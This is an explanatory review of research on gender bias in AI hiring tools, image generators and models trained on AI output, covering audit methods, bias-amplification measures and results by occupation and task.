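To isolate the effect of post-training, Wang and colleagues paired ten post-trained models with their pre-trained versions (two shared a pre-trained version). The log ratio for women was 0.0255 before post-training. Post-training increased it by 0.1008, or 396 per cent.

The percentage is so large because the starting point was close to zero. By those figures, a woman would be chosen over an otherwise identical man 50.6 times in 100 before post-training and 53.2 times after it.

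The pre-trained models' choices also hardly depended on the candidates' qualifications, and post-training raised the weight on every qualification by between 235 and 352 per cent. A model that guesses most of the time will show only weak preferences, whether for women or for experience, so it helps to compare the weights with each other. According to the published estimates, being a woman counted for the same as 3.3 months of work experience before post-training and 3.8 months after it. Relative to the qualifications, the weight on being a woman rose by between 10 and 48 per cent. Most of its 396 per cent increase therefore seems to come from models guessing less and applying their preferences consistently. Post-trained models do favour women more than pre-trained ones, as Wang and colleagues say, but the 396 per cent figure is poor evidence that post-training taught models a preference they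 didn't already have.

The advantage for women also depended on what the résumé contained. Post-trained models gave a woman more credit than a man for the same experience and general skills. When a résumé listed no work experience, the women's log ratio fell from 0.136 to 0.096. Economists have found something similar in people, who expect less of a disadvantaged group when information is missing but can be more impressed by its members' achievements.

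Wang and colleagues then looked for a cause in Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample with fully open training data. Its developers included 110,295 safety examples in its post-training. About 5.8 per cent mentioned gender, 5.1 per cent race and 4.6 per cent disability, and examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 34 per cent less common for disability than for gender. These differences may help explain why disabled candidates fared worse than women. But three groups in one dataset are too few to establish a pattern, so the comparison can't show that the examples caused the preference for women. Retraining the model without those examples would test this more directly.

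They also changed only a candidate's label from male to female and measured, at each layer of the network, how far this pushed the model towards selecting that candidate. Post-training had little effect on this push in the early layers but increased it in the later ones. The measurement at the last layer is nearly the same as reading the model's answer, so it mainly confirms the behaviour. Measurements at earlier layers show roughly where in the network the preference builds up, but not why it does.

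*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) tested the small Olmo 3 model, from the same family, before post-training and after each of its three stages. Each version wrote stories about workers in 15 occupations, from prompts that did not state the worker's gender. Compared with the pre-trained version, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times as high after training on preferences, and 3.14 times as high after the final stage, training on tasks with checkable answers. If half the pre-trained model's workers were women, an increase of that final size would bring the share to 76 per cent.

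The first increase is less certain than the later ones, because the pre-trained version needed a differently worded request. Still, post-training raised this model's share of women at every stage, and copying from the example answers can't easily explain this. Words for women outnumbered words for men by only 7.7 per cent in those answers, and most of the 15 occupations appeared there mainly with men. The pre-trained model's share of women was already higher than in American labour statistics for nearly all of a longer list of 84 occupations. Post-training raised the share of women across occupations but left the differences between them in place, so the stereotypes remained.

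Gaebler, Goel and colleagues suspect that developers have overcorrected for bias, as do the economists who studied the 361,000 résumés. That is plausible, but nobody has yet traced the preference for women to a particular set of examples or instructions. Rozado leaves open whether it comes from pre-training or post-training.

### How far the tests resemble real screening

American employers don't normally receive CVs that state the applicant's sex, race and disability at the top, and including these details might prompt a model to treat the task as a test of fairness. Rozado's results suggest that this explains only part of the preference for women. Adding a line stating the applicant's gender raised the share of women chosen from 56.9 to 58.9 per cent, so names alone produced most of the preference.

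A stronger objection is that the models had little information to separate the candidates. Language models wrote Rozado's CVs and job descriptions, and the two candidates in each pair were deliberately similar. Gao and colleagues used real advertisements but gave their models only the employer, job title, location and date. Real applicants differ widely, and gender matters less as a tiebreaker when one of them is plainly better.

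Two studies that used real documents still found a preference for women. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) altered applications for teaching posts in a large American school district, and the models slightly favoured women. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) put different names or pronouns on 120 résumés. Across all models, women were 14.46 per cent more likely to be hired than men with identical résumés. But most of the models offered women lower salaries, which a test of hiring decisions alone would have missed. The pay gap was under three cents in the dollar overall, and the models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are now old.

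The preference extends beyond American jobs. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models in a Japanese setting and found higher scores for women's names in all five, though the difference for Llama 3.3 70B could be due to chance.

All of these experiments test a general-purpose model with a short instruction. Commercial screening tools may hide names, add their own scoring rules or use another kind of model. The Danish recommender described earlier, which learned from recruiters' past choices, listed fewer women than recruiters contacted. The third view therefore describes chatbots used as recruiters better than hiring software in general.

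An average can also hide disadvantages in particular jobs. In Rozado's experiment, the preference for women was stronger in professions where more women already work (a correlation of 0.48). Such a preference would do more to keep men out of nursing, where human employers already tend to discriminate against them, than to bring women into carpentry.

### Whether a tilt towards women is discrimination

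The European Union's ban on direct discrimination protects men as well as women. If two applications differ only in the applicant's name and a program picks the woman's, it discriminates directly against the man, whatever its developer intended. Gao and colleagues reach the same conclusion without referring to the law. They write that a screener favouring either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment.

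European law allows positive action, meaning measures that a member state adopts to bring about equality in practice. An accidental preference for women in a purchased model is hard to defend as such a measure, because nobody adopted it and it applies whether or not women are underrepresented in the job.

Past discrimination against women doesn't cancel the wrong to the individual man. But whether a model's preference for women increases discrimination overall depends on how biased human recruiters already are. Where they prefer men, a model with a mild preference for women might bring the results closer to equal.

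A model can also favour women in every audit and still select fewer women than men. In Wang and colleagues' post-trained models, each year of work experience carried more than four times the weight of being a woman. If a woman has a year less experience than a male applicant because she was caring for a child, and they otherwise match, those weights give her about a 40 per cent chance of being chosen over him. Whether that amounts to indirect discrimination depends on how much the job needs the extra year of experience, which an audit with identical CVs can't measure.

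## Whether models exaggerate the stereotypes in their data

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found that some models that label photographs were more stereotyped than their training data. A model that learns by matching its data ought to be only about as stereotyped as the data. The models tested are now old technology, but later researchers have built on the paper's method of measuring bias amplification.

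### Measuring the exaggeration

Their main collection of photographs, imSitu, records which activity each picture shows and who is doing it. For an activity o and a gender g, the bias score is that gender's share of the pictures:

$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

Here c(o,g) counts the pictures that pair the activity with the gender. Zhao and colleagues calculated the score for the training pictures (b*) and again for the labels that the finished program gave to new pictures (b̃). For each activity they took the gender with the larger share in training, found how much that share had grown, and averaged the growth over the whole set of activities O:

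$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{g}\;\sum_{o:\;b^*(o,g)>1/2}\left[\tilde b(o,g)-b^*(o,g)\right]$$

Women were 66 per cent of the people cooking in the training pictures and 84 per cent in the program's labels, an amplification of 18 points. Cooking was an extreme case, as the average over 212 activities was 5.0 points and only 46 per cent of them showed any amplification. The average rose to 7.2 points for activities in which more than 70 per cent of the pictures showed the same gender. In a second collection, COCO, which records objects such as keyboards instead of activities, the average amplification was 3.6 points.

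A program can produce numbers like these just by choosing the most likely answer when a picture is unclear. Suppose 70 per cent of the nurses in the training pictures are women, and so are 70 of the nurses in 100 new pictures. In half of the new pictures the nurse's gender is clear, and the program correctly counts 35 women and 15 men. In the other 50 the nurse has turned away from the camera, so the program labels each one "woman" because most nurses in the training pictures were women. It reports 85 women in total, an amplification of 15 points, even though it has learned the right proportion.

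If the program guessed "woman" for only 70 per cent of the unclear pictures, it would report 35 + 35 = 70 women, and the amplification would disappear. But it would get only about 79 labels out of 100 right, compared with 85 if it always guessed "woman". Developers usually reward a program for each correct answer, which favours the guess that exaggerates.

The same arithmetic applies to a language model that writes stories. If the model gives "she" a probability of 70 per cent after "the nurse said that" and picks words in proportion to their probabilities, about 70 nurses in 100 stories will be women. If its developer sets it to always pick the most likely word, all 100 will be women.

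*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) found much the same thing in real predictions. The program that Zhao and colleagues had trained on COCO labelled 75.6 per cent of the pictures as showing a man, when only 71.2 per cent did. Wang and Russakovsky changed the confidence score required for the label "man" so that the overall share was correct, and amplification fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. Zhao and colleagues' more elaborate correction, which constrained the gender ratio for each object, reduced it only to 2.1.

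### Which way the bias runs

A program that links men and keyboards too strongly may be wrongly reporting keyboards in pictures of men, or wrongly reporting men in pictures with keyboards. The 2017 formula can't separate these errors. In the COCO pictures that contained a keyboard, 70 per cent of the people were men, but in the program's labels the figure was 83 per cent. Wang and Russakovsky found that the program reported too few keyboards in pictures of men but too many men in pictures with keyboards, so the error was in how it labelled gender.

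They proposed a directional measure, which compares predictions with the truth one step at a time. To find out whether gender distorts the label, it takes each group a (women or men) and each label t (such as "keyboard") and calculates

$$\Delta_{at} = P(\hat T_t = 1 \mid A_a = 1) - P(T_t = 1 \mid A_a = 1)$$

The hat marks a prediction, so Δ is the amount by which the program gives the label to that group too often. To find out whether the label distorts the guess about gender, the measure swaps the roles of A and T. It then averages over all the pairs:

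$$\mathrm{BiasAmp} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal A||\mathcal T|}\sum_{a,t}\left[y_{at}\Delta_{at} - (1-y_{at})\Delta_{at}\right]$$

The switch y is 1 if the group and the label occur together more often than they would by chance, and 0 if they occur together less often. The score therefore rises when a model gives women a "female" label too often or gives it to men too rarely.

The switch also corrects a mistake about which gender an object is associated with. Men were in 56 per cent of the COCO pictures with ovens, so the old formula treated ovens as a male object. But men were in 71 per cent of the whole collection, so ovens were actually associated with women. The program strengthened that association by understating men's share of the oven pictures by 10 percentage points, which the old formula counted as a reduction in bias.

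In hiring, amplification from gender to the label matters most, because the harm comes when an applicant's sex changes her score. In the nurse example, amplification runs the other way, because the program guesses gender from the job. Wang and Russakovsky point out that a developer can eliminate that kind of amplification by not having the program guess anyone's gender.

Both formulas need a true answer to compare with the model's, and a fill-in-the-blank sentence has none. Wang and Russakovsky had an older language model fill in pronouns for people in various occupations, then scored the same answers against several baselines. Amplification was 13.7 points against an equal split of "he" and "she", 3.7 points against Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training text, and −12.5 points against American employment figures. Any claim that a language model amplifies stereotypes therefore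 has to name its baseline.

A score of zero doesn't make a system fair, either, if the records it learned from reflect past discrimination.

### Easy cues and hard questions

Majority guessing explains how amplification can happen, but not when to expect it. To study this, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, used artificial groups instead of women and men so that they could control how biased the data were. They took small pictures of clothes, animals and other objects, randomly divided the kinds of object into two classes, and turned some of the pictures into negatives. The negatives formed one group and the ordinary pictures the other. If negatives were more common in one class, a program could use whether a picture was a negative to guess its class, much as it might use a person's gender to guess their job.

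The programs amplified bias when the data were partly biased, but not when the negatives were evenly spread, since there was then no bias to exaggerate. Amplification was strongest early in training, because the programs learned to spot a negative long before they could tell the objects apart. Hall and colleagues then swapped the roles, so that the program had to detect whether a picture was a negative and the object became the possible shortcut. This time the program at first showed less bias than its data.

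A further experiment overlaid one picture on another and varied how visible each was. One picture determined the class the program had to predict, and the other determined the group. The programs weakened the bias when the group picture was hard to make out. They amplified it once the group picture was clearer than the class picture, and the amplification grew as the group picture became clearer still. Amplification thus appears mainly when group membership is easier to recognise than the class.

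On that account, a program should exaggerate stereotypes most when gender is easy to detect and the thing it has to predict is hard to judge. For example, a first name at the top of a CV is easy to read, but it is difficult to tell from two pages whether the applicant would make a good manager. Applying the account to CVs is an extrapolation, because Hall and colleagues studied only pictures sorted into two classes.

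Amplification also depended on the model's size. Very small models amplified bias because they could learn little beyond the easy cue. Amplification fell as models grew, then rose again in the largest ones. Hall and colleagues suspect that the largest models used the group to become more confident in answers they already had. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. A developer can therefore influence amplification through ordinary choices about size and training, but the settings that minimise it may not be the most accurate.

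### The dispute over image generators

A program that draws pictures from a written prompt must give every person an appearance, even if the prompt mentions only a job. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, asked the open image generator Stable Diffusion for 100 faces in each of ten occupations. Every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant was a woman. Software developers and chefs were men far more often than in American labour statistics.

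Bianchi and colleagues called this amplification, which was accurate relative to the workforce, but the generator didn't learn from the workforce. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared Stable Diffusion with its training data, LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They used 62 occupations and four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 images for each combination. At first the generator seemed to amplify the bias in its data by 12.6 points on average.

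About 60 per cent of the training captions mentioned gender, unlike the prompts. People mention gender more often when it is unexpected, as in "male nurse". Captions gave the gender for 68 per cent of the training images of female mechanics, compared with 30 per cent of those of male mechanics. A prompt for a "mechanic" with no gender given therefore resembles the captions that leave gender out, and those mostly go with pictures of men.

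Women were 25 per cent of the engineers in the training images and 10 per cent in the generated ones. They were also 10 per cent of the engineers in training images whose captions didn't mention gender, so the difference in captions accounted for the entire gap for engineers.

Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training captions that were more and more like the prompts:

| Training images used for comparison | Apparent amplification (points) |
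|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts that don't mention gender | 4.35 |

Finally, they used the training captions as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure understates how much the generator amplifies stereotypes, because many of the captions specified which gender to draw. For captions that didn't mention gender, amplification was 2.05 points, which is small but too large to be chance.

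This is good evidence that most of the apparent amplification in that generator came from the mismatch between captions and prompts. But users write prompts, not captions, and someone who asks for an engineer still gets a woman only one time in ten. The method also left out every occupation in which the training images leaned towards one gender and the generated images towards the other, so it couldn't detect a generator that turned a mostly female occupation into a mostly male one.

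*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) has since measured the link between data and output on a much larger scale. It used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender of about 200 million people in one version of the collection. For more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", it compared the share of women in the training images with the share in images generated by two early versions of Stable Diffusion. A straight-line fit based on the training images accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation between categories in the generated images.

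Girrbach and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from less direct patterns in the data or from amplification. But a close fit can't rule out amplification, because a generator that doubled every departure from an even split would exaggerate every stereotype, and a straight line would still predict its output perfectly. The result does establish that the training images largely determine which categories lean towards women and which towards men.

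### Current image generators

For most newer generators nobody outside the company can repeat these comparisons, because the training images are secret. Researchers compare the output with employment statistics instead, and the results vary widely from one product to another. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) used Finnish figures to sort occupations into five groups and counted the women whom two commercial generators drew:

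| Occupations in Finland | Women drawn by Ideogram (%) | Women drawn by DALL·E 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% women | 98.3 | 46.8 |
| Mostly women | 64.8 | 8.9 |
| Balanced | 48.4 | 3.2 |
| Mostly men | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Under 10% women | 7.6 | 1.8 |

Ideogram's images came close to the gender balance of the real workforce. DALL·E 3 drew far too many men. It made every occupation more male, so it exaggerated the stereotype in jobs held mostly by men but not in those held mostly by women. Kazemi and colleagues found the same male default in scripts written by language models.

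Midjourney also drew mostly men in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), where they appeared in 73.9 per cent of 134 images for prompts that didn't specify gender. The share was 82.1 per cent when the prompt named the occupation and 65.7 per cent when it described what the person does.

The share of men in images generated by Stable Diffusion hasn't fallen steadily with newer versions. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four successive versions. The share of men was 77.0 per cent in the oldest version, rose to 81.0 per cent in the third, and fell to 70.1 per cent in the newest. In a small trial covering five of the occupations, 70 of 100 images from OpenAI's GPT-image-1 showed men, compared with about 84 per cent of those from the Stable Diffusion versions.

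These figures may be unreliable, because an automatic classifier decided each person's gender and one author checked only 50 of its answers. It classified 40 per cent of the nurses drawn by SDXL, the third version, as men. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) tested SDXL and five other open generators on hospital staff, and all six drew only female nurses. Different prompts might explain some of the difference, but the classifier may also have mistaken many women for men. If so, Gupta and Brown's results overstate the male default.

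*Beyond the Prompt* found that 92 to 100 per cent of the surgeons drawn by five of the generators were men, compared with about 83 per cent of surgeons in Britain. Like the all-female nurses, these results exaggerate the stereotype, at least relative to the workforce. The sixth generator, FLUX, drew mostly female surgeons and made 83 per cent of hospital directors women. Depending on the product, current generators can therefore exaggerate a stereotype, reverse it or match the workforce.

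One possible cause has nothing to do with the training images. Most generators have a setting, the guidance scale w, that controls how closely a picture follows the prompt. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) divides a generator's bias into a part that comes from the model and a part that comes from this setting. Guidance aims to draw a picture x for a prompt y with probability

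$$p^{w}(x \mid y) \propto p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^{w}$$

A higher w favours pictures that fit the prompt unusually well. Suppose the generator produces women and men equally often without a prompt, and a picture of a woman fits "nurse" 7/3 times as well as a picture of a man. At w = 1, women are 70 per cent of the nurses. At w = 2, the ratio becomes (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, and women are 84 per cent. At w = 7.5, the setting that Gupta and Brown used, women would be more than 99 per cent.

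Real generators don't follow this arithmetic closely, and Gupta and Brown got mixed results for many jobs at that setting. Still, the calculation shows how a user who only wants sharper pictures could make them more stereotyped. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports that changing the settings for generating a picture can make the same trained model amplify or reduce bias.

### Models that learn from AI output

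AI output can affect later models by changing what people believe or how employers and applicants behave. It can also affect them directly, if developers train them on web text that earlier models generated. The Gender Equity Policy Institute counts this among its four mechanisms of bias.

In the nurse example, if a second program learns from the first one's labels and guesses in the same way, it starts from 85 per cent women and reports 92.5 per cent. A third reports about 96 per cent. If the programs instead guess in proportion to their data, the share stays at 70 per cent. So a feedback loop makes a stereotype grow only if each step amplifies it, but even slight amplification adds up if the loop runs for long.

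Experiments with language models suggest that bias doesn't always increase when a model is fed its own output. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) began with 50 instructions such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse". Gemma 2, a small Google model with about two billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), wrote five new instructions from each. It then repeated the process twice on its own output, producing 6,250 instructions in the last round. The researchers ran this from starting sets with low, medium and high bias.

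They measured bias in three ways. From one generation to the next, they tracked the share of instructions that an embedding placed much closer to typical "male" instructions than to typical "female" ones, or the reverse, and the share of gendered instructions that paired a pronoun with a stereotypical job. To compare ways of reducing bias, they measured how strongly a simple classifier trained on the instructions leaned towards one gender.

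| Starting set | Bias by meaning, first to last generation | Bias by pronoun and job, first to last generation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.080 to 0.109 (+36%) | 0.200 to 0.342 (+71%) |
| Medium | 0.180 to 0.134 (−26%) | 0.467 to 0.579 (+24%) |
| High | 0.273 to 0.203 (−26%) | 0.542 to 0.535 (−1%) |

When measured by meaning, bias rose if it started low and fell if it started higher. Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that the model pulls text towards its own level of bias, between 0.11 and 0.13. But the high set was still well above that range after three generations, so the common level is partly a forecast. The rise from the low start is also uncertain, because a score of 0.080 on 50 instructions represents only four of them. When measured by pronouns and jobs, bias grew in two of the three sets and hardly fell in the third.

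A bigger limitation is that nobody retrained the model. It kept rewriting its own text with the same parameters, so it isn't surprising that the text drifted towards the model's tendencies. The experiment can't show what happens to a model that is trained on such text.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, retrained a model on its own output. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 short biographies written by people, equally divided among 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies and trained it on those, repeating this for five rounds. In "seeded" writing, the model continued the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real biography. In "few-shot" writing, it saw three real biographies as examples and wrote a new one.

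They also varied where each round of training started. In the recursive version, each round continued from the previous round's model, so any changes could build up. In the iterative version, only the text carried over, and training started afresh each round.

After each round, the model read real biographies and chose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. The main measure combines the differences between the model's accuracy for women and for men in each profession, so a higher number means a larger gap.

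| Training | Before AI text | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, seeded | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Recursive, few-shot | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 |
| Iterative, seeded | 13.18 | 17.51 | 17.40 | 14.15 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Iterative, few-shot | 13.18 | 16.39 | 16.44 | 18.15 | 19.66 | 18.90 |

The gap rose in the first round in all four versions, and in three of them it was still much higher at the end. In the recursive seeded version, the model became worse at recognising male nurses and female professors, as expected if it were amplifying stereotypes. Proskurina and colleagues call this "fairness collapse" and say that it appears before the model's general abilities decline. The first-round results support this claim, since the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed.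 The gap later peaked at 20.37, but by then the MMLU score had fallen from 42 to 34 per cent, so the largest increase came in a model that was already deteriorating.

The recursive few-shot version is the exception, but its recovery is probably not a real improvement. Its MMLU score ended below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing on a four-option test, and it also became worse at recognising professions. A model can treat women and men more equally simply because it misidentifies everyone's profession.

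Other measures match the main one only in part. The score on one test of stereotyped associations doubled in the recursive seeded version, from 0.51 to 1.02. On another test, CrowS-Pairs, the model preferred the stereotyped sentence 57.8 per cent of the time before training on any AI text and 55.6 per cent after five rounds, with no steady trend in between. The main measure also jumps by three or four points between consecutive rounds, so a single small rise is weak evidence of a trend.

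These experiments show that training on AI text can widen a gap between women and men without any change in society. They can't show how fast this is happening in commercial models, which are far larger and whose developers can filter AI text and mix it with human writing. Earlier research that Proskurina and colleagues cite found that keeping enough human text can prevent or limit the general decline, but their experiments didn't test whether it would also stop the gender gap from growing.

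The direction of the loop in large models is just as uncertain. If Kattamuri and colleagues are right that a model pulls text towards its own level, the next generation will inherit the present one's leanings. Gadhia and colleagues found that post-training made Olmo 3 write about more women in every occupation. Later models trained on such a model's stories could write about still more women and keep the differences between nurses and engineers.

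## How AI judgments of women and men differ by occupation and task

A model may favour women for nursing and teaching jobs but men for building and driving jobs, so two audits of it can reach opposite results and both be correct if they cover different occupations. Audits also set different tasks, and a model that scores a woman's résumé as highly as a man's may still suggest a lower salary for her. *Automating inequality?*, published in *PNAS* on 16 November 2026, best separates the differences by occupation from the differences by task.

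### Writing a résumé, then scoring it

Websites now sell AI-written résumés to job seekers and AI screening to employers, so a model can affect the same application twice. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024) is a preregistered plan by a team at Bocconi University to measure the two effects separately. The outcomes to be compared are the content of the résumés and the rate at which they pass screening.

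*Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the published paper, lists the six models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek 3.2 and Mistral Large 3. The models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the American labour market, an average of 60 per model and occupation. The researchers varied the job seeker's gender at random and kept the rest of the request the same, then had models score the résumés and suggest a salary.

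The résumés for women more often stressed friendliness, readiness to help colleagues and willingness to take on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. The researchers deleted names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, and trained a separate program to guess from the remaining words whether a model had written the résumé for a woman or a man. It was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for random guessing.

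An employer that removes names before screening may therefore hide applicants' gender less well than it intends. But Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out that the 81 per cent applies to these generated texts and doesn't measure how well an employer could tell a real applicant's gender. A program trained on thousands of similar documents can use faint patterns that a recruiter would miss.

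Both wording and gender affected the scores. Models scored the same document differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender. A woman could therefore be disadvantaged when a model wrote her résumé and again when a model scored it. Hiding her gender or rewriting the résumé alone would address only one of the two effects.

Bias at the writing stage is probably easier for an applicant to fix than bias in scoring. When the researchers supplied detailed information about education and experience, the differences in content shrank, presumably because the models had fewer details to generate. Most real job seekers can supply such details. The bias in scoring persisted, however, and an applicant can do little about it.

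### How opposite gaps cancel

The average gap between women's and men's scores across all 98 occupations was close to zero. But women scored about 2.7 per cent lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10 per cent of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80 per cent.

Such gaps can cancel out in an average across occupations. Suppose a model scores equally qualified electricians and speech therapists, and employers interview everyone who scores at least 75 points. Among electricians, men's scores are spread evenly from 55 to 95 and women's from 53 to 93. Among speech therapists, women's scores are spread evenly from 55 to 95 and men's from 53 to 93.

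| | Electricians | Speech therapists | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's average score | 75 | 73 | 74 |
| Women's average score | 73 | 75 | 74 |
| Men who pass (%) | 50 | 45 | 47.5 |
| Women who pass (%) | 45 | 50 | 47.5 |

Whether the model appears to treat women and men alike depends on which jobs are included. It appears to do so in the last column, but an audit with three occupations like speech therapy and one like electrical work would show women scoring a point higher on average.

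Using realistic numbers of applicants doesn't reveal the problem either. If 90 of every 100 would-be electricians are men and 90 of every 100 would-be speech therapists are women, 49.5 per cent of each sex passes overall, because most people apply for the job in which the model favours them. The model disadvantages the ten women who applied to be electricians and the ten men who applied to be speech therapists, whose success would reduce occupational segregation.

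The table also shows how a small difference in scores can matter. Two points out of 75 is a gap of 2.7 per cent, but losing two points would put one man in 20 below the pass mark. In the Bocconi team's simulation of hiring, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screen in occupations where women hold under 10 per cent of the jobs. A gap of that size matters more when fewer people pass. A woman's chance of passing is about a tenth lower than a man's if half the men pass, but nearly half lower if only one man in ten does.

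SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) collects experts' reactions. In it, Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School says that earlier studies contradicted one another because of gaps that cancel each other out. He describes AI as a mirror of the labour market that penalises whichever sex is in the minority. He calls the differences small, and thinks they matter mainly because software may apply them to thousands or even millions of applications. The European Union's AI law classes recruitment systems as high-risk, and he wants auditors to test them separately for each occupation.

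That advice is sound, but cancellation explains only some of the disagreement. When Rozado made models choose between candidates, the models combined favored women in every profession, so there were no opposite gaps to cancel. That preference nearly disappeared when the models rated one CV at a time, the method used in the *PNAS* study, so the task matters as well as the occupation.

Audits may also appear to contradict each other partly because they tested models from different periods. An abstract on Elass's 2025 CV describes an earlier round of the Bocconi project, which used models that predate GPT 5.4. It reports that the models discriminated against women, and did so more when they both wrote and screened the applications. In the published results, the average gap is near zero.

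### Asking a model to be neutral

The researchers found that telling the models to ignore gender changed almost nothing. Asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 per cent, whatever the occupation.

The instruction to favour women was therefore many times too strong for a gap of 2.7 per cent. It would raise the invented female electricians from 73 points to nearly 90, compared with 75 for the men. It would also help female speech therapists, who already had an advantage, and leave male applicants for that job much further behind. Kazemi and colleagues found a similar problem with scripts. When asked for a balanced cast, most models included more women than men.

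One likely reason is that neither instruction includes any information about the model's own error. Because the gap changes sign between occupations, correcting it would require shifting the model's judgments one way for electricians and the other way for speech therapists. Carrasco Farré says that, in his experience, many companies rely on such instructions.

### An exception in Mexico

Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) tested a different labour market in *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, and most of their results fit the idea of a mirror. They built CVs for six occupations from common Mexican names, large employers in Mexico and addresses in the three biggest cities. GPT-4o scored 2,350 CVs per occupation, just over 14,000 in all, on a scale from 1 to 10. It then scored them again with only the first name and stated gender switched.

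GPT-4o received the CVs in groups of ten, so an applicant's score might depend partly on the others in the group. The researchers reshuffled the groups for the second round and randomised the order within each group. Across thousands of CVs, the effect of being grouped with stronger or weaker applicants should average out.

The same CV scored higher with a man's name for truck driver and software developer jobs, and higher with a woman's name for nursing and primary school teaching jobs. But women also had the advantage for chief financial officer, a senior job that mostly men hold, whereas a model that only copied the workforce would have favoured men for that job.

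People in Mexico may lean the other way. Cruz and colleagues cite an experiment by Carrillo-Viramontes and colleagues in which undergraduates ranked four invented candidates. The students ranked men higher for financial manager and accountant, and women higher for cleaning. This is only a rough human baseline, because students aren't recruiters and a financial manager isn't a chief financial officer, but it suggests that GPT-4o reversed one stereotype about work while keeping others.

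Kazemi and colleagues found a weak form of the same pattern in scripts, where doctors and legislators were women somewhat more often than local people's answers implied. Developers may focus on countering stereotypes about prestigious jobs and neglect others, such as truck driving. Neither study tested that explanation, and the Mexican results come from a single model released in 2024.

Cruz and colleagues also changed the reported age on the CVs, and its effect again depended on the job. Older candidates fared slightly worse in technical and physically demanding work and slightly better in caring work. An audit that tested gender at only one age, or age in only one occupation, could miss how these factors combine.

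### Choosing between Mr X and Ms X

In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave six small open-weight models the text of 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal, but no CVs. For each advertisement, the model had to choose which of two equally qualified candidates, Mr X or Ms X, should get an interview.

Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs, but they varied widely. Ministral chose the woman 1.4 per cent of the time, Gemma 87.3 per cent, and Llama 3.1, the closest to an even split, 41 per cent. The models had no CVs to compare, so they could base their choices only on gender and the job. The experiment therefore measures associations between gender and jobs directly, but it is a poor guide to how the same models would treat two real applicants.

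The wording of the request mattered about as much as the choice of model. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 to act as a recruiter with a disagreeable personality, it chose women in 11 per cent of the cases where it made a choice. When they described the recruiter as very open to new experience, the figure was above 95 per cent. An employer who adds a sentence about the recruiter's character for an unrelated reason could reverse the model's average preference.

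Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi then asked what would remain if a developer corrected the average. Each model gives a probability of choosing the woman, so they adjusted the cut-off until every model chose women for exactly half the jobs. To measure how differently the model distributed women and men across occupations, they used the dissimilarity index:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|\frac{w_i}{W}-\frac{m_i}{M}\right|$$

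Here $w_i$ is the number of women chosen in occupation i and W is the total across all occupations, with $m_i$ and M the same for men. D is the share of the chosen women who would have to change occupation to match the men's distribution. Suppose a model picks the woman for 30 of 100 electrician interviews and 70 of 100 speech therapist interviews. Women get half of the 200 interviews, but 30 per cent of the chosen women are in electrical work, compared with 70 per cent of the chosen men, so D is 40 per cent.

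With the real advertisements, the index ranged from 21 per cent for Granite and Qwen to 38 per cent for Gemma, so considerable segregation remained even with equal numbers of women and men overall.

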